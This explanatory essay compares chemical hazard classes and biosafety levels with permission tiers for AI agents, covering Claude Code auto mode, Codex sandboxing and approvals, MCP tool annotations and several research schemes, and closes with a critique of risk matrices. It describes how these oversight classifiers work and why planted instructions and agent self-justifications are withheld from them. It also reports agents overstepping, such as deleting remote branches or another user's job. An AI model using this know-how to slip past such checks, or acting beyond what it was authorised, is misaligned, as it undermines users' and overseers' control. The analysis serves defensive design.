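# Risk tiers for AI agent permissions: lessons from chemical hazard classes and biosafety levels

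## What a risk tier is, and how chemicals, pathogens and agent actions are sorted

A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories, each with a fixed set of controls. Chemical regulators use tiers to decide what a label must include, and laboratories use them to decide what kind of room and equipment a pathogen requires. Software companies have recently begun to use them for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as editing a file or sending a message. With a few tiers, the company doesn't have to write a rule for every possible action, and the user doesn't have to approve every one. Coarse tiers also lead to errors and disputes, which chemists and microbiologists have documented in their own fields for decades.

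*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of what a permission system has to decide. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository; programmers keep some on their own machines (local branches) and others on a server they share with colleagues (remote branches). The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the local ones.

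Before such a command runs, the software around the agent can let it through, stop and ask the user, or refuse. Anthropic blocks it in this case, partly because the deletion is destructive and irreversible and partly because the request was vague. The second reason concerns what the user authorised rather than the command itself. Chemical classification has no equivalent, since arsenic is equally poisonous whether or not someone asked for it.

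### Hazard, risk and control

Hazard is the capacity of a thing or action to cause harm. Risk is the likelihood and size of harm in a particular use, given the hazard, the circumstances and the controls. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), which the EU, the United States and many other countries have written into law, expresses the relation in shorthand as hazard × exposure = risk. A user who cannot make a substance less toxic can therefore still lower the risk by keeping it off the skin and out of the lungs.

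The same distinction applies to the branches. Deleting a remote branch always carries the same hazard, since it can remove the only shared copy of somebody's work, but the risk varies widely. Programmers lose almost nothing if they have already merged the branch into the main version of the code, whereas a colleague who put a month of unmerged work there and kept no other copy could lose all of it.

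A control is anything that lowers the risk, such as a glove, a locked door or an approval prompt. Controls don't change the hazard itself, and they can fail. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* lists the case of a graduate student in Singapore who caught the SARS virus in 2003 in a laboratory at the second-strictest biosafety level.

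A risk tier both describes an item and triggers a control. "Category 3" means that a substance's lethal dose lies within a certain range, and the supplier of a Category 3 substance must print a skull and crossbones on the drum. This combination makes tiers easy to use, because a warehouse worker who sees the skull need not know any toxicology. But a wrong description also brings the wrong control, and a supplier who dislikes the control has a reason to dispute the description.

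### How the GHS sorts poisons

Acute toxicity, the harm from a single or short exposure, is a good first example because its categories depend mostly on one number, the LD50. This is the dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half the test animals, so a lower LD50 means a more toxic substance. The rat is the preferred test animal for substances that people might swallow. Each category covers a range of LD50 values, and a substance's category determines its label. The values that separate neighbouring categories are called cut-offs.

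| GHS category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Symbol | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
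| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Category 1 is the most dangerous. Categories 1 and 2 carry the same symbol, signal word and statement, so a person reading the bottle cannot tell them apart. According to the United Nations text, the transport sector is the main user of the category 1 cut-offs, which it uses to assign dangerous goods to packing groups. The classification is therefore more detailed than the labels, and the transport rules use the extra detail.

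The cut-offs also depend on how the substance gets into the body. For skin contact, they are 50, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 mg/kg. A substance with an LD50 of 100 mg/kg by both routes therefore falls into category 3 for swallowing and category 2 for skin contact. When both routes matter, the symbol and signal word are those of the more severe category.

Even this scheme leaves room for judgement. When tests on several species give different values, the classifier has to pick the most appropriate one from the sound studies. Evidence from human poisonings also counts. Category 5, the loosest, covers substances of fairly low toxicity that might still endanger vulnerable people. Its upper limit of 5,000 mg/kg is only nominal, because reliable evidence of significant toxic effects in humans can put a substance there without any LD50 in the range. On welfare grounds, the United Nations discourages animal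 tests at such high doses unless the results are very likely to bear directly on human health.

The GHS treats each category as a building block that a government may leave out. A government should not move the cut-offs of the categories it keeps, and if it adopts a category, it should also adopt all the more severe ones in that class. It can therefore drop categories only from the mild end of a class.

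The EU used this freedom when it put the GHS into law through its regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). *Concept and overview of CLP after the revision*, a European Chemicals Agency presentation (Annys, 2025), marks acute toxicity category 5 as absent from CLP, and CLP's own chapter, *Acute toxicity*, has four categories. Table salt, with an oral LD50 in rats of roughly 3,000 mg/kg, therefore falls in category 5 under the full GHS scale but has no acute toxicity category under CLP. Both classifications are correct under their own rules, so further experiments on rats would not remove the difference.

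Annys describes CLP as "hazard based", not risk based. This is true of the classification step, where the category depends on what the substance can do, regardless of who uses it or how carefully. The GHS leaves decisions about risk, such as workplace exposure limits, to national authorities. But legislators can attach further controls to the same categories. For example, the revised CLP bars the sale of acutely toxic products at refill stations, where customers fill their own containers, so a classification based on tests in rats can determine how a shop may sell a cleaning product.

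The oral cut-offs of 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 are the same in the UNECE (2009) text of the GHS and the tenth edition of 2023. CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* reported that an eleventh edition came out in September 2025, with global warming potential among its additions.

### Two scales for pathogens

Microbiologists describe a pathogen's danger on one scale, the risk group, and set the controls on another, the biosafety level (BSL), which covers a laboratory's working practices, equipment and building. Both scales usually run from 1 to 4. Unlike in the GHS, the highest number marks the most dangerous pathogens and the strictest laboratories.

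National definitions of the risk groups differ somewhat. *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* compares several, of which the Australian and New Zealand version is fairly typical. Group 1 microorganisms, such as baker's yeast, are unlikely to cause disease in humans or animals. Group 2 pathogens, such as *Salmonella*, may infect a laboratory worker, but effective treatment exists and the risk of spread is limited. Group 3 pathogens, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, usually cause serious disease, though doctors can usually treat or prevent it. Group 4 pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, usually cause life-threatening disease, may spread easily between people, and usually have no effective treatment.

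These criteria depend on the available treatments and vaccines as well as the pathogen, so a new vaccine could justify moving a virus down a group even if the virus hasn't changed. The name "risk group" is accurate to that extent, because the scale combines hazard with circumstances that the GHS leaves out of its toxicity categories.

Each biosafety level adds precautions to those of the level below. A BSL-1 laboratory can be an ordinary teaching room with open benches and a sink for washing hands. At BSL-2, the level of many hospital diagnostic laboratories, staff limit access, put up biohazard signs, take precautions with needles and use a safety cabinet for work that might cause splashes or airborne droplets. BSL-3 adds protection against pathogens that spread through the air. A tuberculosis research laboratory at this level has self-closing double doors and a ventilation system that draws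 air inward and does not recirculate the exhaust. A BSL-4 laboratory for Ebola work occupies a separate building or an isolated zone. Its staff either wear full-body suits with their own air supply or handle everything inside sealed cabinets, and they all shower on the way out.

The two scales use matching numbers, and many rules treated them as one. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* describes the traditional model, in which a risk group 2 organism automatically called for BSL-2, however the laboratory handled it. The World Health Organization now favours case-by-case assessment in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*.

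The biosafety level recommended for a pathogen can change with the task, even though its risk group stays the same. *Orientia tsutsugamushi*, the bacterium that causes scrub typhus, is commonly placed in risk group 3. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* quotes US guidance that recommends BSL-2 for procedures that do not grow the bacterium and BSL-3 for all other handling of infectious material.

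### Tool calls and permissions

A language model produces text and cannot delete anything by itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, or arguments, for that one use. Ordinary software then carries out the request. In the branch case, the tool was a command line and the argument was the text of the delete command.

A permission is a rule that determines whether a tool call may run, needs approval or is refused. Some permissions cover a whole tool, while others depend on the call's arguments. The same command line can delete remote branches or harmlessly list them, and a rule for the whole tool has to treat both calls alike. Claude Code uses such rules by default, requiring approval for every shell command and every file write, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A finer rule can single out dangerous calls.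 For example, the default rules for auto mode, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, explicitly name the deletion of remote branches. Finer rules require a person or program to work out what each call will do before it runs.

Many tools come from outside the application that runs the agent. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to external tools, that application is called the host, and the program that supplies the tools is called the server. An accounting firm might offer a server with one tool that looks up invoices and another that deletes them, and any host that follows the standard could make both available to its agent. The server's developer knows what the tools do and writes their descriptions. The host has to decide which calls to allow, often based on little more than those descriptions. Chemical buyers are in much the same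 position when they rely on a supplier's label.

A permission system produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless action and a false negative when it allows a dangerous one. If Claude Code had deleted the remote branches when the user wanted only the local ones deleted, that would have been a false negative. Blocking a deletion that the user had clearly asked for would be a false positive. A designer can eliminate false negatives by blocking everything, or false positives by allowing everything, but reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

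### Wrong tier, disputed tier, changed tier

People who complain that an item is "in the wrong tier" may mean quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

Misclassification means placing an item in the wrong tier for its true properties under the scheme's own criteria. A supplier who misreads an LD50 of 40 as 400 will put a category 2 poison in category 4, where the label has an exclamation mark instead of a skull. Everyone can agree on the rule, and on the correct answer once they check the data. Agents make the same kind of error, and Anthropic gives the example of an agent that mistakes someone else's branch for its own.

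In a boundary dispute, the parties disagree about what the criteria mean or cover, so better measurement alone would not settle it. For example, *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* argues that the scrub typhus bacterium's place in risk group 3 is not enough reason to require BSL-3 for all infectious work with it. Infection records can inform that argument, but someone still has to decide whether to assign tiers to pathogens or to procedures. Similarly, two engineers who knew every fact about the repository could still disagree about whether deleting the branches is "irreversible" if a colleague happens to have a copy.

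Category drift is a change over time in what a tier contains or requires while its name stays the same. One example is the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that Anthropic introduced in 2023 for whole AI models, loosely modelled on biosafety levels. At first, "ASL" could refer either to a class of models or to a set of safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from October 2024 it referred only to safeguards. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic kept the term for the protections on existing models but stopped using fixed lists of controls for future ones because it considered such lists "overly rigid". The current version, 3.4, is dated July 2026 and still has an appendix on ASLs (Anthropic, 2026). Readers who find the term in an old document therefore need to check the date to know what it meant.

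## How AI agent actions are sorted into tiers today

Some permission systems assign a tier to each tool, so every call to that tool gets the same treatment. Others assign a tier to each call, taking its arguments into account, and a few assign one tier to a whole agent before it acts. Tool-level tiers are the easiest to apply because the host only has to look up the tool's name in a list.

### Tiers for tools

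Since March 2025, developers of MCP servers have been able to describe each tool with four yes-or-no labels, called annotations. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains what the annotations mean and which value a host should assume when one is missing.

| Annotation | Question | Assumed if missing | What a host might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the approval prompt if the answer is yes |
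| destructiveHint | Can its changes delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them? | Yes | Show a warning before the call |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or systems? | Yes | Check the output for hostile instructions |

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. If the developer of the accounting server adds no annotations, a host should assume that the tool for looking up invoices can destroy data, as the tool for deleting them can. The developer has to mark the look-up tool as read-only before the host can stop prompting users for every look-up. Hosts vary in how strictly they apply these defaults, and many servers have no annotations. The meaning of openWorldHint also depends on where the server runs, since "outside" may mean outside a company's network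 or outside a single laptop.

The labels are only hints because a host cannot verify them. The developer of a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. While MCP's maintainers were reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The specification is a compromise. It requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, and lets each host decide how much weight to give them. A company could therefore let its own read-only tools run freely, but not those from a server that an employee found online. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most hosts don't yet draw this distinction and trust any server the user has installed.

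In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), researchers at the bank Barclays, used keywords rather than suppliers' labels to sort tools into tiers. They wanted to predict from a language model's internal activity how risky its next action would be, and they needed labelled examples to train the predictor. The tools came from a dataset of agent transcripts from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Searches and look-ups went into the low tier, limited forms of writing and creation into the medium tier, and authentication, outbound communication and dangerous commands into the high tier. This produced 920 low-tier tools, 27 medium and 21 high. High-tier tools were therefore about 2% of the total, but agents used them disproportionately often. In one test set, 69 of 987 tool calls (7%) were high-risk.

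A name is a rough guide to what a tool does. Tatsat and Shater's scheme, which they describe as heuristic, puts a tool named "run-code" in the medium tier and "python_exec", which also runs code, in the high tier. The first may run in a safer environment, but the name doesn't show that. A permission system built on the scheme would inherit such inconsistencies.

SemaClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents from the appliance maker Midea, sorts tools into two tiers, mainly by where they come from (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *SemaClaw*, 2026). Tools bundled with the framework, such as memory search, run without approval. By default, the user must approve every file operation, every call to an outside service and every call to an MCP server they have installed, which they can do by pressing a button in a Telegram chat. This keeps unfamiliar software from acting unnoticed, but a user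 who installs a weather tool has to approve each forecast.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) sorts 15 credentials that a company issues to its agents, such as read access to a database, into three tiers: refuse by default, grant with a justification, and grant by default. Before the agent starts work, a classifier reads the user's request and predicts which credentials the task needs. Granting a high-risk credential requires a higher-confidence prediction. An engineering agent asked to summarise a page of the company's wiki would get only read access to the wiki, although its department is entitled to twelve other tools. The design is attractive because an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have. Noyan has published the architecture and 600 synthetic task prompts for training the classifier, but has left testing the full system to later work.

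### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the permission system in the earlier example about deleting remote branches, starts with a list of tools and ends by judging the particular call. Anthropic first offered it as an option, then made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, the company said that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

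An agent asked to fix a failing test begins by reading the code. Tools for reading files, searching text and navigating code cannot change anything, so they are on a fixed allowlist and run immediately. Calls that match the user's own "always allow" rules also run immediately, unless the rule is very broad. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program lets it do almost anything, so auto mode ignores the rule and sends those calls for further checks. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Many users have written broad rules for convenience, and Anthropic concedes that its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

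Next the agent changes a source file. Edits inside the project folder also run without further checks, because the user can review them later in the version control history. An agent could write a harmful script this way, but running it requires a separate call, at which point the system's next layer examines the script's contents.

Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model that takes the place of the human approver. This covers shell commands, web requests, tools from outside servers, file operations beyond the project folder, and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take over part of the job. The classifier works in two stages:

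1. It answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it clears the call, the call runs.
2. If it flags the call, it goes through the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Most calls pass at the first stage, which keeps the system fast and inexpensive to run. The second stage allows many harmless actions that the first would have blocked, but it also lets through a few additional dangerous ones.

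The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the conversation. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations because they might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by asserting that the user had already agreed. It also strips out the results of earlier tool calls, since an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or a file. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID or invented it. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages, which produced the version that missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. By August 2026, Anthropic had also given the classifier some facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Before a command that could discard work not yet saved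 in version control, the classifier also received the repository's current state.

The classifier applies its rules in a set order. It first compares the call with more than twenty block rules, which fall into four groups:

- destroying data irreversibly or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unfamiliar repository
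- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work

It then checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. Finally, it considers what the user authorised. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than permission to act. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the job might belong to someone else.

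An exception lets the agent push its fix for the failing test to the branch it is working on, but pushing straight to the main branch matches a block rule. Users can change the block rules, the exceptions and the list of trusted servers and services. By default, the classifier trusts only the current repository.

A user can get past many of these blocks by clearly asking for the action. Anthropic later added hard denials for actions that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says. The main example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can also add their own hard denials.

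A blocked agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

### Codex's sandbox and approval policies

Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, relies first on a boundary around its workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces a sandbox mode that limits what the agent's commands can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex stops to ask for approval.

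In Codex's usual sandbox mode, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands within the project folder, with network access switched off. A stricter mode permits only reading, and a third removes the boundaries. OpenAI lists three common approval policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", the agent works freely inside the sandbox, and Codex asks for approval when the agent needs to go beyond it. Under "never", Codex doesn't ask, and the agent can do only what the sandbox allows. For a folder under version control, Codex recommends the usual sandbox with "on-request". For other folders it recommends the read-only mode, since mistakes there would be harder to undo.

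These settings would handle the branch clean-up differently from auto mode. Deleting a remote branch requires the network, so Codex would stop and ask. It would also ask before deleting a local branch, because the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps its records is read-only even inside the sandbox. Codex could still delete an ordinary project file without asking. Whether it asks does not depend on what the user meant by "old branches".

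Intent becomes a factor if the user hands approvals to a second model, an option called auto-review. The reviewer considers only actions that already need approval. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where policy allows. High-risk actions need enough authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule. The reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run. OpenAI separated this job from the main agent because an agent built to finish tasks has an incentive to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle.

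Codex uses the annotations that developers give their MCP tools. It always requires approval for a tool marked as destructive, even if the developer has also marked it as read-only.

### Rating a call by its consequences

Some schemes define their tiers by what a tool call would do. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) uses four tiers. R0 is for reading, such as searching a calendar. R1 is for small changes that are easy to reverse, such as renaming one's own file or saving an unsent draft. R2 is for changes that outsiders can see or that affect money or privacy, and R3 is for actions that are destructive or hard to reverse, such as permanently deleting a file. The tier depends on the arguments as well as the tool, so a search limited to a few records may be R0 while a bulk export through the same tool is R2 or R3.

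Younesi built the scale for a system in which a small language model on the user's device proposes each action and a gate decides whether to pass the step to a larger model in the cloud. The gate requires more confidence at higher tiers before it lets the small model act. The tests give little evidence that the tiers helped. The system completed 82.7% of 52 test tasks both with and without the risk information when the rate of hand-offs was equal. With the risk information, it took one fewer wrong action at R2 or above, and the test contained no R3 actions. Younesi therefore does not claim that the tiers improve performance.

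Risk tiers and controls need not match one to one. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) assigns each call one of five risk levels and, separately, one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a simpler scheme to customers who build agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve" tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run, but the system notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person, who should receive a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history so far. If that person doesn't respond in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The customer assigns actions to tiers and writes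 those assignments into rules that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. The "notify" tier saves time, but it protects people only if someone can still correct a mistake after being notified.

### Tiers for whole agents

An organisation may have to decide whether to deploy an agent before anyone knows which calls it will make. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a method for this decision. The assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data and the routes by which data can leave. A single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in Tier 3 (high risk). Otherwise, a single 2 puts it in Tier 2. The framework also includes an average score with a threshold of 1.5, but this never changes the result, because an average that high requires at least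 one score of 2, which already puts the agent in Tier 2.

The rule prevents many low scores from hiding one serious danger. One example, a decision-support system, has an average score of only 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. The rule also moves agents into higher tiers. Of seven example agents, four are in Tier 3 and three are in Tier 2, including a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept. Tier 3 controls include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and, in some cases, board approval.

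Even with a detailed rubric, an agent's tier can depend heavily on who scores it. Transaction agents execute purchases and payments, yet Liu and colleagues give their example of one a score of 1 for "action authority". The rubric reserves that score for read-only or advisory agents and assigns a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions. A score of 3 would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

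Stanford University requires staff to classify every AI system as low, moderate or high risk before deployment and to update the classification when the system's capabilities change. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* classifies a read-only search tool that handles low-risk data as low-risk. A system is high-risk if it can take irreversible actions or work across important university records without human oversight. High-risk systems need human oversight, an annual review and a tested way to shut them off. Stanford also advises that a human should approve all external communications, spending, deletions and changes to permissions, with no exception for low-risk systems.

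Singapore's government also has voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. It launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The first of the framework's four parts covers assessing and limiting an agent's risks. An update on 20 May added case studies of organisations applying the guidance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The case studies cover topics including third-party agents and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated system too readily.

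### An email to an outside recipient

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a delivery date to an outside supplier. The agent has a tool named "sendemail" from an MCP server the user installed. The schemes would handle this message as follows.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Tier for this email | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatsat and Shater | Tool name | High | Sandbox, block or request approval (proposed uses) |
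| Zhu and colleagues | Origin and reach of the tool | External | Ask the user every time |
| Noyan | Credential | High-risk | Grant only with high confidence that the task needs it |
| Younesi | Call | R2 | Require more confidence before the small model may act |
| Anthropic, auto mode | Call and user's request | No fixed tier | Classifier allows or blocks |
| OpenAI, auto-review | Call and user's authorisation | Depends on the details | Reviewer allows or refuses |
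| AWS | Action | Approve, if it counts as irreversible | A person approves |
| Stanford | Whole system, plus listed actions | Depends on the system | A person approves external messages |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole agent | Tier 3 for a typical tool-using agent | Organisation-wide checks, none specific to this email |

Small changes to the example show which details matter in each scheme. If the agent writes to the user's own address, the keyword tier is still high because the tool has the same name, but Stanford's advice on external communications no longer applies. If the agent saves the message as a draft, the action drops to R1 on Younesi's scale. Auto mode should allow the original email, since the user named the recipient and a delivery date is harmless. But if the agent attached the company's source code, the hard denial would apply even if the user had asked for the attachment.

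The schemes also differ over whether an email is reversible. A sent email can't be undone once the recipient has read it, so a strict reading of AWS's criteria puts every sent email, however trivial, in the "approve" tier. Younesi reserves R3 for actions that are hard to reverse but places external emails in R2, apparently giving more weight to the limited harm that most of them do. Under MCP's definitions, sending an email isn't destructive, because it adds a message and deletes nothing. The tool's developer could accurately set destructiveHint to false, and a host that prompts only for destructive tools would send the email without the user's approval.

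The controls also differ because their designers had different aims. Younesi's gate may pass the email to a larger model, which is less likely to get the address wrong, but the email may still go out without a person seeing it. Noyan is more concerned with leaks. Noyan's rules, written for a fictional company, don't let an agent hold database access and the right to send external email at the same time. If the delivery date were in the database, the agent would lose the email credential and could not send the message.

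In SemaClaw, whether a message needs approval can depend on which tool sends it. One bundled tool delivers outbound messages and runs without approval. Zhu and colleagues justify the exemption by saying that bundled tools cannot affect outside systems, which is reasonable if the tool can message only the user. If it can also reach other people, the agent would need approval to send the supplier's email through the installed server but not to send the same text through the bundled tool.

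## What is lost when a continuous hazard is cut into a few tiers

A mistake in the email to the supplier might send a driver out on the wrong day. The agent could use the same tool to send a customer list to a competitor. A scheme that puts all outside email in one tier applies the same control to both messages, though the second could do thousands of times more damage. Any scheme with few tiers does this to some extent, because harm varies continuously while the controls change only at the cut-offs.

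Cut-offs also separate items whose hazards are nearly equal. A substance with an oral LD50 of 299 mg/kg is in GHS category 3 and gets a skull on its label, while one with an LD50 of 301 is in category 4 and gets an exclamation mark. No test on rats is precise enough to tell them apart, so the label each receives depends on chance. Adding tiers makes each tier more uniform, but it also adds cut-offs, so more items lie close to one.

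### Unlike items in one tier

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes an agent system that looks for the way to finish a task with the lowest combined cost and risk. Tools that only read or search carry a risk penalty of 0, tools that make small or reversible changes a penalty of 1, and high-risk tools a penalty of 4. The high tier includes sending email, deleting things, sharing files and transferring funds. The designers chose 4 so that one high-risk step would outweigh two medium-risk ones, although 3 would have been enough. The number keeps the tiers in order but doesn't measure damage, so sending an email adds as much to the risk score as transferring funds.

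To put a price on this kind of lumping, a designer needs a rule for when a control is worth its cost. A control is worth applying to a call when:

expected loss × share of the harm that the control catches > cost of the control

Expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A call with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying $60,000 worth of data has an expected loss of $60. If a review costs $5 in staff time and catches 80% of the harm, it pays for itself on any call with an expected loss above $6.25.

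Suppose a tier holds 1,000 calls, 900 with an expected loss of $1 each and 100 with an expected loss of $60 each.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Cost of reviews | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Review all 1,000 calls | $5,520 | $5,000 | $520 |
| Review only the 100 costly calls | $4,800 | $500 | $4,300 |
| Review the calls picked by a sorter that errs 10% of the time each way | $4,392 | $900 | $3,492 |

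The average expected loss in the tier is $6.90, just above the $6.25 threshold, so a designer who looks only at the average will review every call and come out slightly ahead. But reviewing a $1 call costs $5 and prevents 80 cents of harm. Across 900 such calls, that wastes $3,780 of the $4,300 gained by reviewing the other 100. If only 50 of the 1,000 calls were costly, the average would fall to $3.95, and the same designer would review nothing, giving up the $2,150 gain from reviewing those 50.

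The sorter in the last row is any program that tries to pick out the costly calls. If it errs at the same rate in both directions, splitting the tier beats reviewing everything until the error rate reaches about 47%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. This comparison leaves out the price of the sorter. At a 10% error rate, splitting the tier gains $2,972 over reviewing everything, so the designer could spend almost $3 per call on sorting before the advantage disappeared.

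If the sorter skips review of a $60 call, it forgoes $43, while sending a $1 call to review wastes $4.20. A designer with these figures should accept up to ten needless reviews to avoid missing one $60 call. The figures are invented, and nobody knows the expected loss of a real tool call to the dollar. But the method works with rough estimates, as long as the differences between calls in a tier are much larger than the errors in the estimates.

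### Risk matrices and Cox's criticism

Many organisations estimate expected loss with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which every cell has a colour, usually green, yellow or red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. Cox also concluded that the categories are not enough to decide where to spend money on safety, as the tier with an average loss of $6.90 illustrates.

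These results depend on some assumptions. According to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), Cox defined risk as probability times impact, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The basic argument about ranking errors also treats the two as independent and spreads hazards evenly over the grid. Cox then set out what a sensible matrix should achieve at a minimum:

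- Every hazard in a red cell carries more risk than every hazard in a green one.
- A hazard whose probability and impact both rise gradually passes through a middle colour on its way from green to red.
- Equal risks get equal colours, at least at the red and green ends of the scale.

On a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring meets all of these conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

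Even that colouring misranks some hazards. A hazard with a probability of 0.9 and an impact of 0.3 has a risk of 0.27 but falls in a green cell, while one with 0.4 for both has a risk of 0.16 but falls in a yellow cell. Halving the probability and doubling the impact leaves the risk unchanged, so hazards of equal risk lie along a downward-sloping curve. The misranking occurs because the cells have horizontal and vertical borders, which cannot follow that curve however they are arranged.

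The "worse than random" result depends on a particular pattern of hazards. Suppose a two-by-two grid counts scores of 0.5 or more as high. It rates a hazard low if both its frequency and severity are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are. Suppose also that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 then has a risk (severity times frequency) of 0.035 and is rated medium. One with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 has a risk of 0.14 but is rated low. Every medium hazard is in fact less risky than every low one, so a manager who dealt with the medium ones first would be working in the wrong order.

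Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, argue that frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, because organisations have usually worked hardest to make the worst harms rare. They tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996, and found a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The matrix grouped very different risks together, as badly as Cox had warned. Calculated risks in the low tier ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But the matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones. It misranked risks only after Vatanpour and colleagues added four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones.

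Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to make them. Their test was small, covering twelve infections with severity scores based on judgement, and it doesn't show how often real matrices reverse the order of two risks. They also summarise two other replies. Levine, in 2012, proposed logarithmic scales so that a matrix could separate risks that differ by factors of a thousand. Ball and Watt, in 2013, accepted that matrices can misrank risks but objected more broadly that good spending decisions depend on far more than likelihood and consequence.

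Some of the trouble comes from careless design. A review of the oil industry's risk matrices, described by JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, found that most of the papers it examined had matrices with inconsistently coloured cells, where some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) tries to repair the method by proposing a way to derive multi-level hazard warnings from probability forecasts and evaluate them consistently.

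Cox's criticism of lumping applies to every tier scheme, including those for agents. Reversed rankings are mainly a danger when a designer combines two or more scales, as AWS does with impact and reversibility. A scale based on a single measure, such as the LD50, can put substances of different toxicity in the same category, but if the measurements are right, everything in category 2 is more toxic than everything in category 3.

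### The case for few tiers

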